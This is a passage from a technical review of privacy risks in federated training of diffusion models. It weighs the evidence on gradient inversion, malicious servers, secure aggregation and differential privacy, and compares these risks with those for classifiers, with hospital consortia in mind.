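PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(R² / MSE)

R is the largest possible pixel value, and Huang and colleagues use 255. Their errors, however, must be on a much smaller scale. An MSE of 0.00073, their result for faces with known noise, would be an error of about 0.03 on a scale that runs to 255. Nobody could see such an error, and the SSIM would be practically 1 instead of 0.91. Using a peak of 255 with errors on a scale of about one unit adds 48 decibels to every result. Without this mistake, the numbers look like this:

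| Test | MSE | PSNR as reported | PSNR if pixels run from 0 to 1 | PSNR if pixels run from −1 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces, known noise | 0.00073 | 79.5 | 31.4 | 37.4 |
| Bedrooms, known noise | 0.00007 | 89.6 | 41.5 | 47.5 |
| Small images, private noise | 0.36 | 52.6 | 4.4 | 10.5 |

The results with known noise are still good after the correction, but the result with private noise is very poor. Its reported MSE of 0.36 is worse than a plain grey square would get. If pixels run from 0 to 1, every pixel is within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the square's MSE can't exceed 0.25. If they run from −1 to 1, its MSE on CIFAR-10 would be about 0.25.

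The SSIM of 0.54 suggests that the attack recovered some structure. A few extreme pixels may also have inflated the error, since one of the adapted attacks had an MSE of 69, which is possible only if reconstructed pixels can fall outside the valid range. Even so, these results are weak evidence that the server can recover an image when it doesn't know the noise.

In the version published in 2025, Huang and colleagues report that the attack recovers images of 128 by 128 pixels almost perfectly without access to the noise or the timestep, and that it beats the adapted attacks even when those are given both. In the preprint, they had reported that GIDM+ struggled at high resolution. The published method is nearly the same, down to the blocks of 50 steps, and they don't explain why the results improved. They attack one randomly chosen client and support the claim largely with example images.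 If other researchers can reproduce the result, hiding the noise protects a single image much less than the preprint suggested.

The published paper also reports results with part of the attacker's search left out. Without the search for the timestep, the reconstructed image was close to random pixels. Without the search for the noise, it was clearly a face but lacked detail. The timestep offers little protection, though, because it has only 1,000 possible values and a patient attacker could try them all. Most of the protection has to come from the noise, and depends on how the client generates it. Researchers often fix the random seed to make experiments repeatable, and a server that knew the seed could regenerate every ε and t.

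### One image, one step

In both versions of the study, the attacker uses the gradient of a single image after a single training step, whereas FedAvg clients upload only the total change in their model weights after many steps on many images.

For classifiers, Du and colleagues measured how quickly the attack degrades as clients take more training steps. Each client trained on all four of its CIFAR-10 images at every step. The table gives LPIPS, a measure of perceptual distance. Lower values mean the rebuilt image is closer to the original, and Du and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable above 0.1.

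| Local steps before upload | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search over pixels | 0.019 | 0.123 | 0.150 | 0.252 |
| Search with a generator | 0.075 | 0.095 | 0.155 | 0.198 |

The search over pixels failed when a client took two training steps per upload, and both attacks failed when it took four. The sites in the federated brain-scan study took between 50 and 90 steps per upload.

Diffusion training should make rebuilding images even harder, because the client draws new noise and a new timestep each time it uses an image. If the client makes five passes over its data before uploading, as in FedDiffuse, the server must find five noise patterns and five timesteps for every image.

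Repeated training rounds could also help the attacker. The same scan contributes to a site's upload in every round, each time with different noise, so a server could look for a scan that fits many uploads at once. Ren and Zhang mention that some attacks on classifiers accumulate information over several rounds. Huang and colleagues attack a single round, so we can't tell from their results how much a diffusion model would leak over 2,000 rounds.

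The stage of training may also matter, because Du and colleagues found that inversion of classifiers works only early in training. A server attacking a diffusion model could still save early gradients and use them later with the finished generator. It is unclear which stage GIDM was tested on. Huang and colleagues say that they trained for 50 rounds, but their algorithm takes only one gradient per client per round. Fifty such rounds are far too little training for a model to generate convincing faces, so the models probably had more training than this description implies.

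### How well inversion works on current classifiers

The risk of gradient inversion has already affected a real project. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital. The country's privacy authority concluded that an inversion attack might expose sensitive information from the local model weights, and the project was not extended. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025) cites this case to show why assessments of this risk need better evidence.

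The attacker in these tests had the best conditions an honest server could hope for: one image, one step, a known label and a target chosen because it was easy to attack. Of five modern image classifiers tested at 224 by 224 pixels, only Swin-T produced a partly recognisable picture, and with two images in the batch its reconstruction was also noise. The attack failed completely on three object detectors under normal training.

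Small design choices had large effects. An older network, ResNet-18, was vulnerable when it normalised its values before each convolution, but not when it normalised them afterwards. The standard diffusion network of Ho and colleagues also normalises first, which might make it easier to rebuild images from its updates. Valadi and colleagues warn, however, that these are patterns and not proven causes. They also note that the small, low-resolution networks common in medical imaging resemble the ones they found vulnerable.

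The study excludes attackers who use a trained generator, but a server in a diffusion federation always has one. There is good evidence that generators help attackers reconstruct images from classifier updates. *GUIDE* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) trained a diffusion model to clean up the noisy images that other attacks produce. This improved perceptual similarity by up to 46 per cent, and it improved reconstructions even from an update computed over 256 images at 224 by 224 pixels. The attacker needs images similar to the client's to train this model, and the server in a diffusion federation could probably generate them with the global model.

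*Breaking the Privacy Promise* (K., 2026) tests an attack on clients that fine-tune only small LoRA adapters in a vision transformer and so send updates containing less information. A generator again improved the reconstructions, including with larger batches and under FedAvg. These gains are relative to earlier attacks, and even a much better reconstruction may not identify anyone.

A generator can also fill gaps with invented details. Valadi and colleagues started some searches from a partly noisy copy of the target. For the resistant networks, the result was no better than the starting point, so the gradient had added very little. Du and colleagues reconstructed pictures of clocks with the right outline but the wrong time. A server might obtain a realistic brain scan with a lesion that the patient doesn't have. GIDM's results with known noise don't have this problem because the researchers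 compared them with the originals, which a real attacker wouldn't have.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Privacy Leakage from Noise-Perturbed Gradients via Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model to reconstruct images from gradients to which the client had added noise as a defence. The client adds that noise after computing the gradient, whereas diffusion training feeds noise into the network with the image, so the gradient depends on it. An attack that works against the first kind of noise won't necessarily work against the second.

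### Servers that cheat

A server that breaks the protocol can change the model it sends out so that the clients' gradients reveal more. One well-known attack adds a layer that sorts images by a simple property, such as brightness. Suppose a batch contains three images with brightness 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the server sets three neurons to respond above 0.1, 0.4 and 0.7. The first neuron responds to all three images, the second to the two brighter ones and the third only to the brightest. Subtracting the second neuron's gradient from the first neuron's leaves only the darkest image's contribution, and a division like the one in the two-pixel example recovers that image exactly. With enough neurons, this works for large batches.

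Other malicious servers change only the model's weights and add no layer. *Exploring the Vulnerabilities of Federated Learning* (2025) reports that batch size did not affect one such attack, Fishing, but that its reconstructions got worse at higher image resolutions.

Clients can often catch such a server. Wang and Li (2025) note in *Hear No Evil* that common software either refuses to load a model with an unexpected extra layer or ignores the layer. Attacks that change only the weights are harder to spot. The best known of these, SEER, trains the model together with a secret decoder and can extract an image from a batch of 512. Wang and Li found that SEER depends on batch normalisation and on clients taking a single step. It works much worse with group normalisation, which Ho and colleagues use in their diffusion network.

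*On the Detectability of Active Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Carletti, Foggia and colleagues, 2025) tested four recent attacks, including SEER, that were supposed to be hard to detect. Clients could detect them by checking for improbable patterns in the weights and unusual changes in the loss and gradients, without changing the training protocol. This helps only if clients run the checks, and a future attack might be designed to pass them.

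All these attacks target classifiers. Against a diffusion model, a sorting layer would recover the network's input, which is the noisy image x_t rather than the original. At an early timestep, x_t is nearly the same as the original. At a somewhat later one, the server could try to denoise it with the diffusion model it already has. Nobody seems to have tested this.

If the server draws the noise and the timesteps, it may be able to cheat without changing the weights. It could give every image an early timestep and then run GIDM knowing both the noise and the timestep. Checks on the weights would not detect this. Clients can prevent it by drawing their own noise, which takes no extra work.

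### What secure aggregation hides

In a simple version of secure aggregation, each pair of clients agrees on a random number, which one client adds to its value and the other subtracts from its own. If two clients hold the values 3 and 5 and agree on 40, they send 43 and −35. Neither number alone reveals the client's value, but together they add up to 8, the sum of the original values. Real protocols do this for every parameter and must also handle clients that drop out. Ren and Zhang describe secure aggregation as a practical middle ground, since methods such as homomorphic encryption take much more computing and communication.

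For an honest-but-curious server, the effect is similar to that of a larger batch. With five hospitals, the server has to reconstruct images from the combined update of all five, and it can't tell which hospital a recovered scan came from. Inversion quickly fails as the number of images and steps grows, so this should be a substantial obstacle.

Mixing updates doesn't always stop the attack, though. The curious client in Wilson's attack had only all participants' average gradient, but it reconstructed images belonging to all the other clients, using diffusion models to make the results more recognisable. A server that uses secure aggregation receives much the same mixture. With only two participants, as in the Swedish project, secure aggregation doesn't hide either one's update from the other.

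Some malicious servers can also get around secure aggregation. In one attack that Carletti and colleagues review, the server gives each client slightly different layers, so their contributions remain distinguishable in the sum. Clients could defend against this by comparing the models they receive, for example by exchanging a short fingerprint of the weights. A hospital consortium deciding whether to use secure aggregation would also have to consider that it disables most backdoor filters.

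### Are diffusion models harder targets?

If the server knows the noise, a diffusion model seems easier to attack than a modern classifier. GIDM recovered single images of 128 by 128 pixels almost exactly, whereas most of the classifiers that Valadi and colleagues tested revealed nothing recognisable under conditions similarly favourable to the attacker. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because GIDM worked at a lower resolution and had a generator to help it. But every diffusion federation gives the server a generator, so a real attack would have that advantage too.

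If the client keeps the noise secret, the preprint's results suggest that the server cannot rebuild a recognisable image. For one image of 32 by 32 pixels, GIDM+ reached an LPIPS of 0.14, above the level at which Du and colleagues consider an image unrecognisable. Du and colleagues' attacks on a classifier reached 0.02 for four CIFAR-10 images at once. LPIPS values from different studies may not be strictly comparable, but that is unlikely to explain a sevenfold difference. The published version of GIDM contradicts the preprint's finding, and an independent replication with private noise would do more to settle the question than another attack with known noise.

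Hidden noise therefore probably makes a diffusion model's updates harder to invert than those of a classifier of similar size, but a federation shouldn't rely on it alone. There is much stronger evidence that large batches and many local steps make inversion harder, at least for classifiers, and most federations use both anyway to save bandwidth. The clients most at risk are those that upload after every step, train on one or two images at a time, or let the server choose the noise. Under plain FedAvg, even a client that avoids all three sends the server a locally trained model, and the server may be able to sample copies of training images from it without inverting the update.

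## Whether privacy can be guaranteed without ruining the images

Large batches and hidden noise make gradient inversion harder, but unlike differential privacy (DP), they don't limit what a better attack could recover. In DP, the clients or the server add enough random noise that no single record, or no single client, can change the result much. This added noise also makes the generated images worse.

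### Clipping and noise at every training step

The usual way to train a neural network with DP is differentially private stochastic gradient descent, or DP-SGD. Naseri, Hayes and De Cristofaro (2020), in *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning*, applied it to federated classifiers. In each training step, a client does the following:

1. It computes a separate gradient g for each record in the batch.
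2. It shortens any gradient longer than a cap S by multiplying it by S/‖g‖.
3. It adds up the gradients and adds Gaussian noise to every coordinate of the sum.
4. It divides by the batch size, updates the model and adds the step's privacy cost to a running total.

With a cap of 1, for example, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, shrinks to (0.6, 0.8), while (0.3, 0.4), which has length 0.5, stays the same. Each record can then change the sum by at most 1, so the client can add enough noise to mask a change of that size.

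Every training step uses up some of the privacy budget. If we simply add the ε of each step, 2,000 steps at ε = 0.01 come to ε = 20. The moments accountant, a more careful method, gives a much lower total for the same noise. Naseri and colleagues point out that some defences clip updates and add a little noise in every round without tracking the total ε, which ends up too large to protect anyone.

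### Why the noise hurts large generators

Noise is added to every parameter's gradient, but the cap limits the length of each image's gradient as a whole. In a model with 5.8 million parameters, the size Mendieta and colleagues used, noise with a standard deviation equal to the cap forms a vector about 2,400 times as long as the cap. The gradients from a batch of 128 images add up to at most 128 times the cap, even if they all point the same way, so the noise is at least about 19 times as long as the signal.

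Training can still work because the noise points in a new random direction at each step and partly cancels out. Larger batches also help, but a hospital with 1,500 scans can't make its batches much larger.

A classifier needs as much privacy noise as a diffusion model with the same number of parameters, but the noise probably harms the diffusion model more. In diffusion training, an image's gradient also depends on the timestep and noise drawn for that image, so it is already erratic. A diffusion model also has to predict thousands of values accurately, while a classifier only has to rank the right label first.

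Carlini, Hayes, Nasr and colleagues report in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* that DP-SGD made their CIFAR-10 models diverge, and that clipping alone or noise alone was enough to make training fail. Smaller models and simpler images have worked better, as in Sebag and colleagues' experiments on handwritten digits. *RPGen* (2026) tries to make diffusion models less sensitive to DP noise by preparing them for harmful changes to their parameters.

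### Hiding a whole hospital

DP-SGD as described above protects single records. To protect a whole client, the server clips each client's entire update, averages the updates and adds noise to the average.

Guaranteeing privacy without ruining the images is very difficult with only a few clients. Suppose five hospitals take part in all 2,000 rounds, as the sites in the brain-scan study did, and want ε = 10 for each hospital with δ = 0.00001. By a standard accounting rule, the server would have to add noise to every coordinate of the summed update, at about 25 times the cap on each hospital's update. For a model with 5.8 million parameters, the length of the noise vector would be about 60,000 times the cap, while the length of the summed update could be at most five times the cap. Fewer rounds would help, but a federation this small is unlikely to get both a useful image generator and a meaningful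 guarantee for each hospital.

Naseri and colleagues report that privacy guarantees harm classifiers less. With four clients and ε = 5.8 for each client, accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 82 to 69 per cent. That drop is surprisingly small for so few clients, so a hospital consortium shouldn't rely on the result until somebody has reproduced it.

### What DP stops and what it doesn't

The protection depends on what the guarantee covers and who adds the noise:

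| Threat | Clients add noise to protect each record | Server adds noise to protect each client |
|---|---|---|
| Membership inference by an outsider or another client | Limited | Limited |
| Membership inference or gradient inversion by the server | Limited | No protection |
| Copies of a training image in the global model | Limited, but less so if the image has duplicates | Limited |
| Learning what one hospital's patients are like | Little protection | Limited, if ε is small |
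| A backdoor planted by one client | No protection if that client leaves out the noise | Limited, if ε is small |

The limit on copying follows from the definition of differential privacy. If a model trained without a patient's scan would produce a near-copy of it with probability p, a model trained with the scan does so with probability at most e^ε · p + δ. This limit is strict at ε = 1 but very loose at ε = 10.

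In practice, DP often protects better than its formal guarantee implies. Naseri and colleagues let a malicious server attack a CIFAR-100 classifier trained by four clients. Without DP, the server's membership guesses were 91 per cent accurate. When the clients used DP-SGD with ε = 8.6, accuracy fell to 53 per cent, close to the 50 per cent expected from random guessing. The formal guarantee at that ε is so weak that it provides almost no assurance, so a stronger attack might still succeed. Clipping without a proper guarantee reduced the accuracy of a passive attack by another client only from 73 to 72 per cent.

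DP did much less to hide general facts about a client's data. When ten clients jointly trained a classifier to recognise gender in photographs, the attacker tried to infer the race of the people in another client's photographs. Applying DP to whole clients at ε = 8.1 reduced the attack's score only from 87 to 85 per cent. At ε = 4.7, the gender classifier was only 57 per cent accurate, which made it nearly useless.

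Client-level DP limits a malicious client's influence, although it wasn't designed for that purpose. If a backdoor would otherwise appear with probability p, one client can raise that to at most e^ε · p + δ. Naseri and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 classifiers with 100 clients, ten per round, one of them malicious. The attacker tried to make the classifier label red cars as cats. The attack worked about 90 per cent of the time without a defence, 48 per cent with client-level DP at ε = 6 and 8 per cent at ε = 2.8.

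Record-level differential privacy is much weaker against a malicious client because each client has to apply it to its own training. When the honest clients used DP-SGD and the attackers didn't, backdoors worked better than with no defence. The honest clients had clipped their updates and added noise to them, while the attackers had left theirs unchanged.

Server-side clipping avoids this problem, but it conflicts with secure aggregation, because a server that sees only the sum of the updates can't clip each one unless the protocol includes a way to check their size. Clipping updates from the start of training also ruined Gan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 diffusion model.

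### Sharing noised images instead of gradients

Patel and colleagues avoid noisy gradients altogether. Their personalised method splits the denoising process at a timestep t₀:

1. Each client trains a diffusion model on its own data for timesteps 1 to t₀. This private denoiser never leaves the client.
2. The client limits the size of each image, adds the noise for timestep t₀ and uploads the result once, with its label.
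3. The server pools the noised images and trains a shared diffusion model to generate more like them.
4. To make a new image, a client starts from pure noise and runs the shared model, which produces a new noised image. It then runs its private denoiser for t₀ steps to turn that into a clean one.

The method relies on the fact that noise hides fine detail before large shapes and colours. Noised images from different hospitals therefore look more alike than the originals, and the shared model can learn what they have in common. Each hospital's private denoiser adds the detail found in that hospital's scans.

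Clients send the server a noised version of each uploaded image instead of gradients. The server therefore cannot invert gradients to reconstruct the images, but the noise has to protect all of them.

Ordinary diffusion training also adds noise, but this doesn't make it private. The trainer has the clean image and uses the exact noise as the target, so the gradient depends on both. Patel and colleagues criticise an earlier method whose privacy claim relied on noise that the training procedure had access to. In their own method, the client adds noise before uploading and never reveals that noise to the server.

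### How the split point sets ε

In the lecture, Patel and colleagues introduce local DP with a survey method from 1965. A teacher asks each student whether they have ever cheated, and the student answers truthfully with probability 3/4 and falsely otherwise. A "yes" is then three times as likely from a student who cheated as from one who didn't, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. No single answer proves whether a student cheated, but the teacher can still estimate how many did.

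The personalised method does the same with images. The client first limits the size of an image x, treating its pixel values as one long vector:

clip(x) = x · min(1, C/‖x‖)

With C = 15, an image of length 30 has all its pixel values halved, which lowers its contrast. The client then uploads

x̃ = √ᾱ · clip(x) + √(1−ᾱ) · z

where z is fresh Gaussian noise and ᾱ is the value of ᾱ_t at t₀. Dividing by √ᾱ gives clip(x) + σz, with σ² = (1−ᾱ)/ᾱ. For any two possible images, the server therefore faces two bell curves of the same width σ, with centres at most 2C apart. The larger σ is compared with C, the more the curves overlap and the harder it is to tell which image the client uploaded.

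The proof measures this overlap with a quantity called Rényi divergence, which for an order γ above 1 is at most γ · 2C²/σ². Converting it to ordinary DP adds ln(1/δ)/(γ−1). Choosing the γ that makes the total smallest gives

ε = 2C²/σ² + C · √(8 ln(1/δ)/σ²)

In an example from the lecture, C = 10, t₀ = 690 and δ = 0.00001. With the common noise schedule, ᾱ is about 0.008 and σ² about 124. The two terms are 1.6 and 8.6, which makes ε about 10. Moving the split point changes it a lot:

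| Split point t₀ | Weight left on the image (√ᾱ) | Noise σ relative to the clipped image | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 96 |
| 600 | 0.16 | 6.1 | 21 |
| 690 | 0.09 | 11 | 10 |
| 800 | 0.04 | 26 | 4.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 157 | 0.6 |

A later split gives more privacy but leaves the server less to learn from. Larger images also need a later split, because an image with more pixels is a longer vector and needs a larger C. For ε = 10, Patel and colleagues split at 690 for coloured handwritten digits, 740 for CIFAR-10 and 850 for faces from CelebA. The private denoiser therefore runs most of the denoising steps in all three cases.

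An ε of 10 usually guarantees little privacy, but here we can calculate a tighter limit because each upload contains Gaussian noise added only once. Suppose an attacker must decide which of two known images produced an upload. With C = 10 and t₀ = 690, no test with a 1 per cent false-positive rate would succeed more than 30 per cent of the time. For a patient with four scans, however, the limit rises to about 90 per cent.

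In their conference abstract, Patel and colleagues promise formal guarantees "for each client", but the theorem protects each image separately. A hospital that uploads thousands of scans gets no useful guarantee for its data as a whole. The method also treats labels as public, so if a hospital uploads a noised scan labelled "Alzheimer's disease", the noise does not protect the label.

### Attacks on the shared model

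Patel and colleagues tested whether the shared model reveals membership, using PIA, one of the established attacks on a model's noise predictions. The table compares it with centrally trained models without DP. Each cell gives the AUC, then the share of members found at 1 per cent false positives:

| Dataset | Shared model, 300 epochs | Central model, 300 epochs | Central model, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
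| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 / 0.8% | 0.53 / 1.2% | 0.82 / 8.8% |
| Coloured digits | 0.50 / 1.1% | 0.63 / 1.5% | 0.996 / 93.4% |
| CelebA | 0.50 / 0.9% | 0.62 / 3.3% | 0.996 / 93.3% |

The attack on the shared model did no better than guessing. But the central models also leaked fairly little after 300 epochs, so longer training partly explains the contrast with 1,000 epochs. An attacker with only the shared model also has less information than the server, which could compare a candidate scan directly with every noised upload.

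They measured memorisation using Gu and colleagues' definition of a copy, and report strong protection. We would expect this, because the model they tested has seen only heavily noised images and its outputs show little more than rough colours and layout. A copying test on the finished images would be more informative, because the private denoiser trains on clean data and could memorise it.

In the reconstruction tests, attackers tried to recover original images from noised uploads. One attacker used only the shared model, while another also had a denoiser trained on similar data. For CelebA, this denoiser had learned from 10,000 images of women and 50 of men without black hair, and the attacker tried to reconstruct images of men with black hair. The reconstructed faces were visibly different from the originals.

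This evidence consists of example pictures, with no measure of how much the attacker recovered. A denoiser can generate a plausible face that has little to do with the upload, so a wrong face doesn't rule out a partial leak, such as the background or hair colour. The attacker's training data also contained no men with black hair. A curious hospital in a real federation would probably have scans much closer to the ones it wanted to reconstruct.

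None of these tests involved a malicious client. The server trains the shared model itself, so a client can't change the training procedure to plant a backdoor like BadDiffusion. A client could still upload misleading images, or private images with too little noise. The server could catch crude attempts by checking whether each upload has the expected amount of noise.

### What the personalised method gains

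Patel and colleagues gave each client many images of some classes and few of others. These are the FIDs of the first client's images, averaged over its common and rare classes:

| Training | CIFAR-10 | Coloured digits | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central, no DP | 16.95 | 1.66 | 12.71 |
| FedDM, no DP | 18.60 | 1.70 | 13.15 |
| Personalised method, ε = 10 | 27.82 | 3.26 | 23.10 |
| Client alone | 28.16 | 4.09 | 32.40 |

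The method closed about half of the gap between training alone and ordinary federation for faces, and about a third for digits. For CIFAR-10 it closed less than 4 per cent, so the client would have got images of nearly the same quality by training alone.

Rare classes benefited most, with the FID for a client's rare kinds of face falling from 41.4 to 28.1. Patel and colleagues also trained classifiers on the synthetic images. When clients collaborated instead of training alone, accuracy rose from 49 to 70 per cent on faces but only from 55 to 57 per cent on CIFAR-10. The benefit of collaborating grew as the CIFAR-10 data was divided among more clients, from four up to 128, because each client had less data of its own.

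They also derived a formula for how much a client should gain. For a simplified dataset made of Gaussian clusters, the error is roughly proportional to

(2/(2+3σ²)) · (1/N) + (3σ²/(2+3σ²)) · (1/n)

where n is the client's number of examples of a class and N is the number across all clients. With little noise the first term dominates, and the client does about as well as if it had everyone's data. But at ε = 10 with C = 10, σ² is about 124, so more than 99 per cent of the weight falls on the client's own data. The formula would therefore predict almost no gain, which fits CIFAR-10 but not the faces. A likely reason is that a few coarse features, such as background and hair colour, vary so strongly between photographs of faces that they survive the noise.

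For ordinary handwritten digits at ε = 10, the personalised method reached an average FID of 6.96, compared with 33.73 for a federated diffusion model trained with DP-SGD. But a federation could publish the whole DP-SGD model, whereas the personalised method protects only the shared part and gets much of its image quality from a private denoiser that has no privacy guarantee. On CIFAR-10, Patel and colleagues report an FID of 38.4 for a private model that started from public photographs, which is worse than even a client training alone without DP.

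### Tables, masks and compressed data

DP-SGD should be easier to use on tables than on images, since a row has far fewer values. *Federated Diffusion Modeling with Differential Privacy for Tabular Data Synthesis* (2024) describes a system for hospitals and banks in which each institution trains a diffusion model on its own records with DP. The server combines these models into one that generates synthetic rows. Patel and colleagues caution that success on tables doesn't carry over easily to images, because the noise DP adds can destabilise the denoising process.

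*PRISM* (2025), a method for federated generative models, searches for a useful subnetwork inside a randomly initialised network. Clients use random masks to help choose which connections to keep. It sends 48 per cent less data per round than the approaches in its comparison. With ε = 9.8 and evenly distributed data, a version without one of its components reached FIDs of 48.6 on handwritten digits, 54.7 on clothing and 57.1 on faces. The full version did better, and both compare well with private GANs. But these FIDs are still high for such simple images, and the comparison doesn't include a diffusion model or an attack.

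A latent diffusion model could reduce the damage by adding the noise to a compressed version of each image. *Personalized Federated Training of Latent Diffusion Models with Privacy Guarantees* applies the personalised method this way to high-resolution faces. It reports that compression works best when it keeps different kinds of image clearly apart, because those differences then survive the noise. As before, the guarantee covers what clients send to the server, and private denoisers restore the detail. The clients also need an autoencoder to compress the images. If they train it together on private scans without DP, as the brain-scan sites did, it could leak information outside the guarantee.

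In *FedDP-PALD* (Islam Sk., Hossain and Shawon, 2026), clients share even less. Five simulated clients first train a network that turns chest X-rays and heart recordings into codes of 64 numbers. Each client then divides its codes for each class into four groups and uploads only the average of each group, with noise added. The server trains a diffusion model on samples from a distribution built around these averages.

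Averaging codes greatly reduces the noise needed for privacy. If each code has length at most C, replacing one record changes the average of n codes by at most 2C/n. With 100 records in a group, the noise has to mask a change only a hundredth as large as when the client uploads a single code. The average for a rare disease with only five records would need far more noise.

A membership attack on the averages had an AUC of 0.62 without DP, 0.51 at ε = 8 and 0.50 at ε = 1. But the DP guarantee covers only the averages. The clients trained the network with ordinary FedAvg, and an attack on the network had an AUC of 0.58. The server also used statistics about the spread of the codes, and these had no DP protection.

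The method generates synthetic codes rather than images, so there is no FID to compare. A classifier trained on the synthetic codes at ε = 4 found every abnormal case in the test data but wrongly flagged 37 per cent of the normal ones, about the same as a classifier trained on real codes. It was worse at ranking cases by risk, with an AUC of 0.91 compared with 0.97. In a separate comparison, the synthetic codes covered only 13 per cent of the variety among real abnormal cases.

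Islam Sk. and colleagues also found that the classifiers' average AUC was slightly higher at ε = 1 than at ε = 8. Because the results varied a lot between runs, they don't conclude that more noise helps. The X-rays and heart recordings came from different people, whom the researchers paired by diagnosis, so the results are weak evidence of how the method would work on real patients.

### Releasing only samples

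A federation can also keep the model's weights private and publish a fixed set of generated images. Outsiders then can't put a trigger into the starting noise or query the model's noise predictions, which the strongest membership attacks need. They also can't generate millions more images to search for rare copies. The hospitals can check every image against their own scans before publication.

Releasing only samples doesn't guarantee privacy, however. If the model memorised a scan, ordinary sampling may reproduce it, as in the medical models of Dar and colleagues. A malicious client might also adapt its attack by training the model to occasionally produce a private image from ordinary noise. If one image in 1,000 were such a copy, a release of 100,000 would contain about 100. Checking for near-duplicates would probably reveal these copies, but nobody seems to have tested the attack.

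If the generator has a DP guarantee, all its samples have the same guarantee, however many the federation publishes. This doesn't apply to finished images from the personalised method, because they pass through the hospital's unprotected denoiser. A hospital can use them internally, but publishing them could expose its patients. To extend the guarantee to published images, the hospital would have to train that denoiser with DP too, which would bring back the loss of image quality the method was designed to avoid.

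Hiding the weights from outsiders also doesn't hide them from the clients and the server. Hahn and Lee's method samples jointly from local models without exchanging their weights, and can add differential privacy. But if the party coordinating the sampling can query each local model's predictions, it may still be able to infer whether a particular image was in that model's training data.

### Whether DP costs more for diffusion models than for classifiers

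The closest comparison uses CIFAR-10, with each client holding only a few classes. With 100 clients, Naseri and colleagues' classifier was 84 per cent accurate without differential privacy (DP), 79 per cent accurate with record-level DP at ε = 7, and 67 per cent accurate at ε = 2.5. Mendieta and colleagues trained diffusion models with DP at ten clients, then used the generated images to train a classifier. That classifier was 28 per cent accurate at ε = 10, a weaker guarantee, compared with 57 per cent without DP.

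Guessing would give 10 per cent accuracy. With DP, the directly trained classifier kept about 93 per cent of its advantage over guessing, and the one trained on synthetic images kept 38 per cent. The networks and training schedules differed, and Mendieta and colleagues allowed only one upload per client, so DP doesn't explain the whole difference. But their clients each had about ten times as much data, which should have reduced the accuracy lost to DP.

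A fair test would use the same clients and the same ε to compare a classifier trained with DP on the real images against one trained on synthetic images from a DP generator. Until someone runs this test, hospitals that need only a diagnostic classifier have good reason to train it with DP instead of building a private image generator first.
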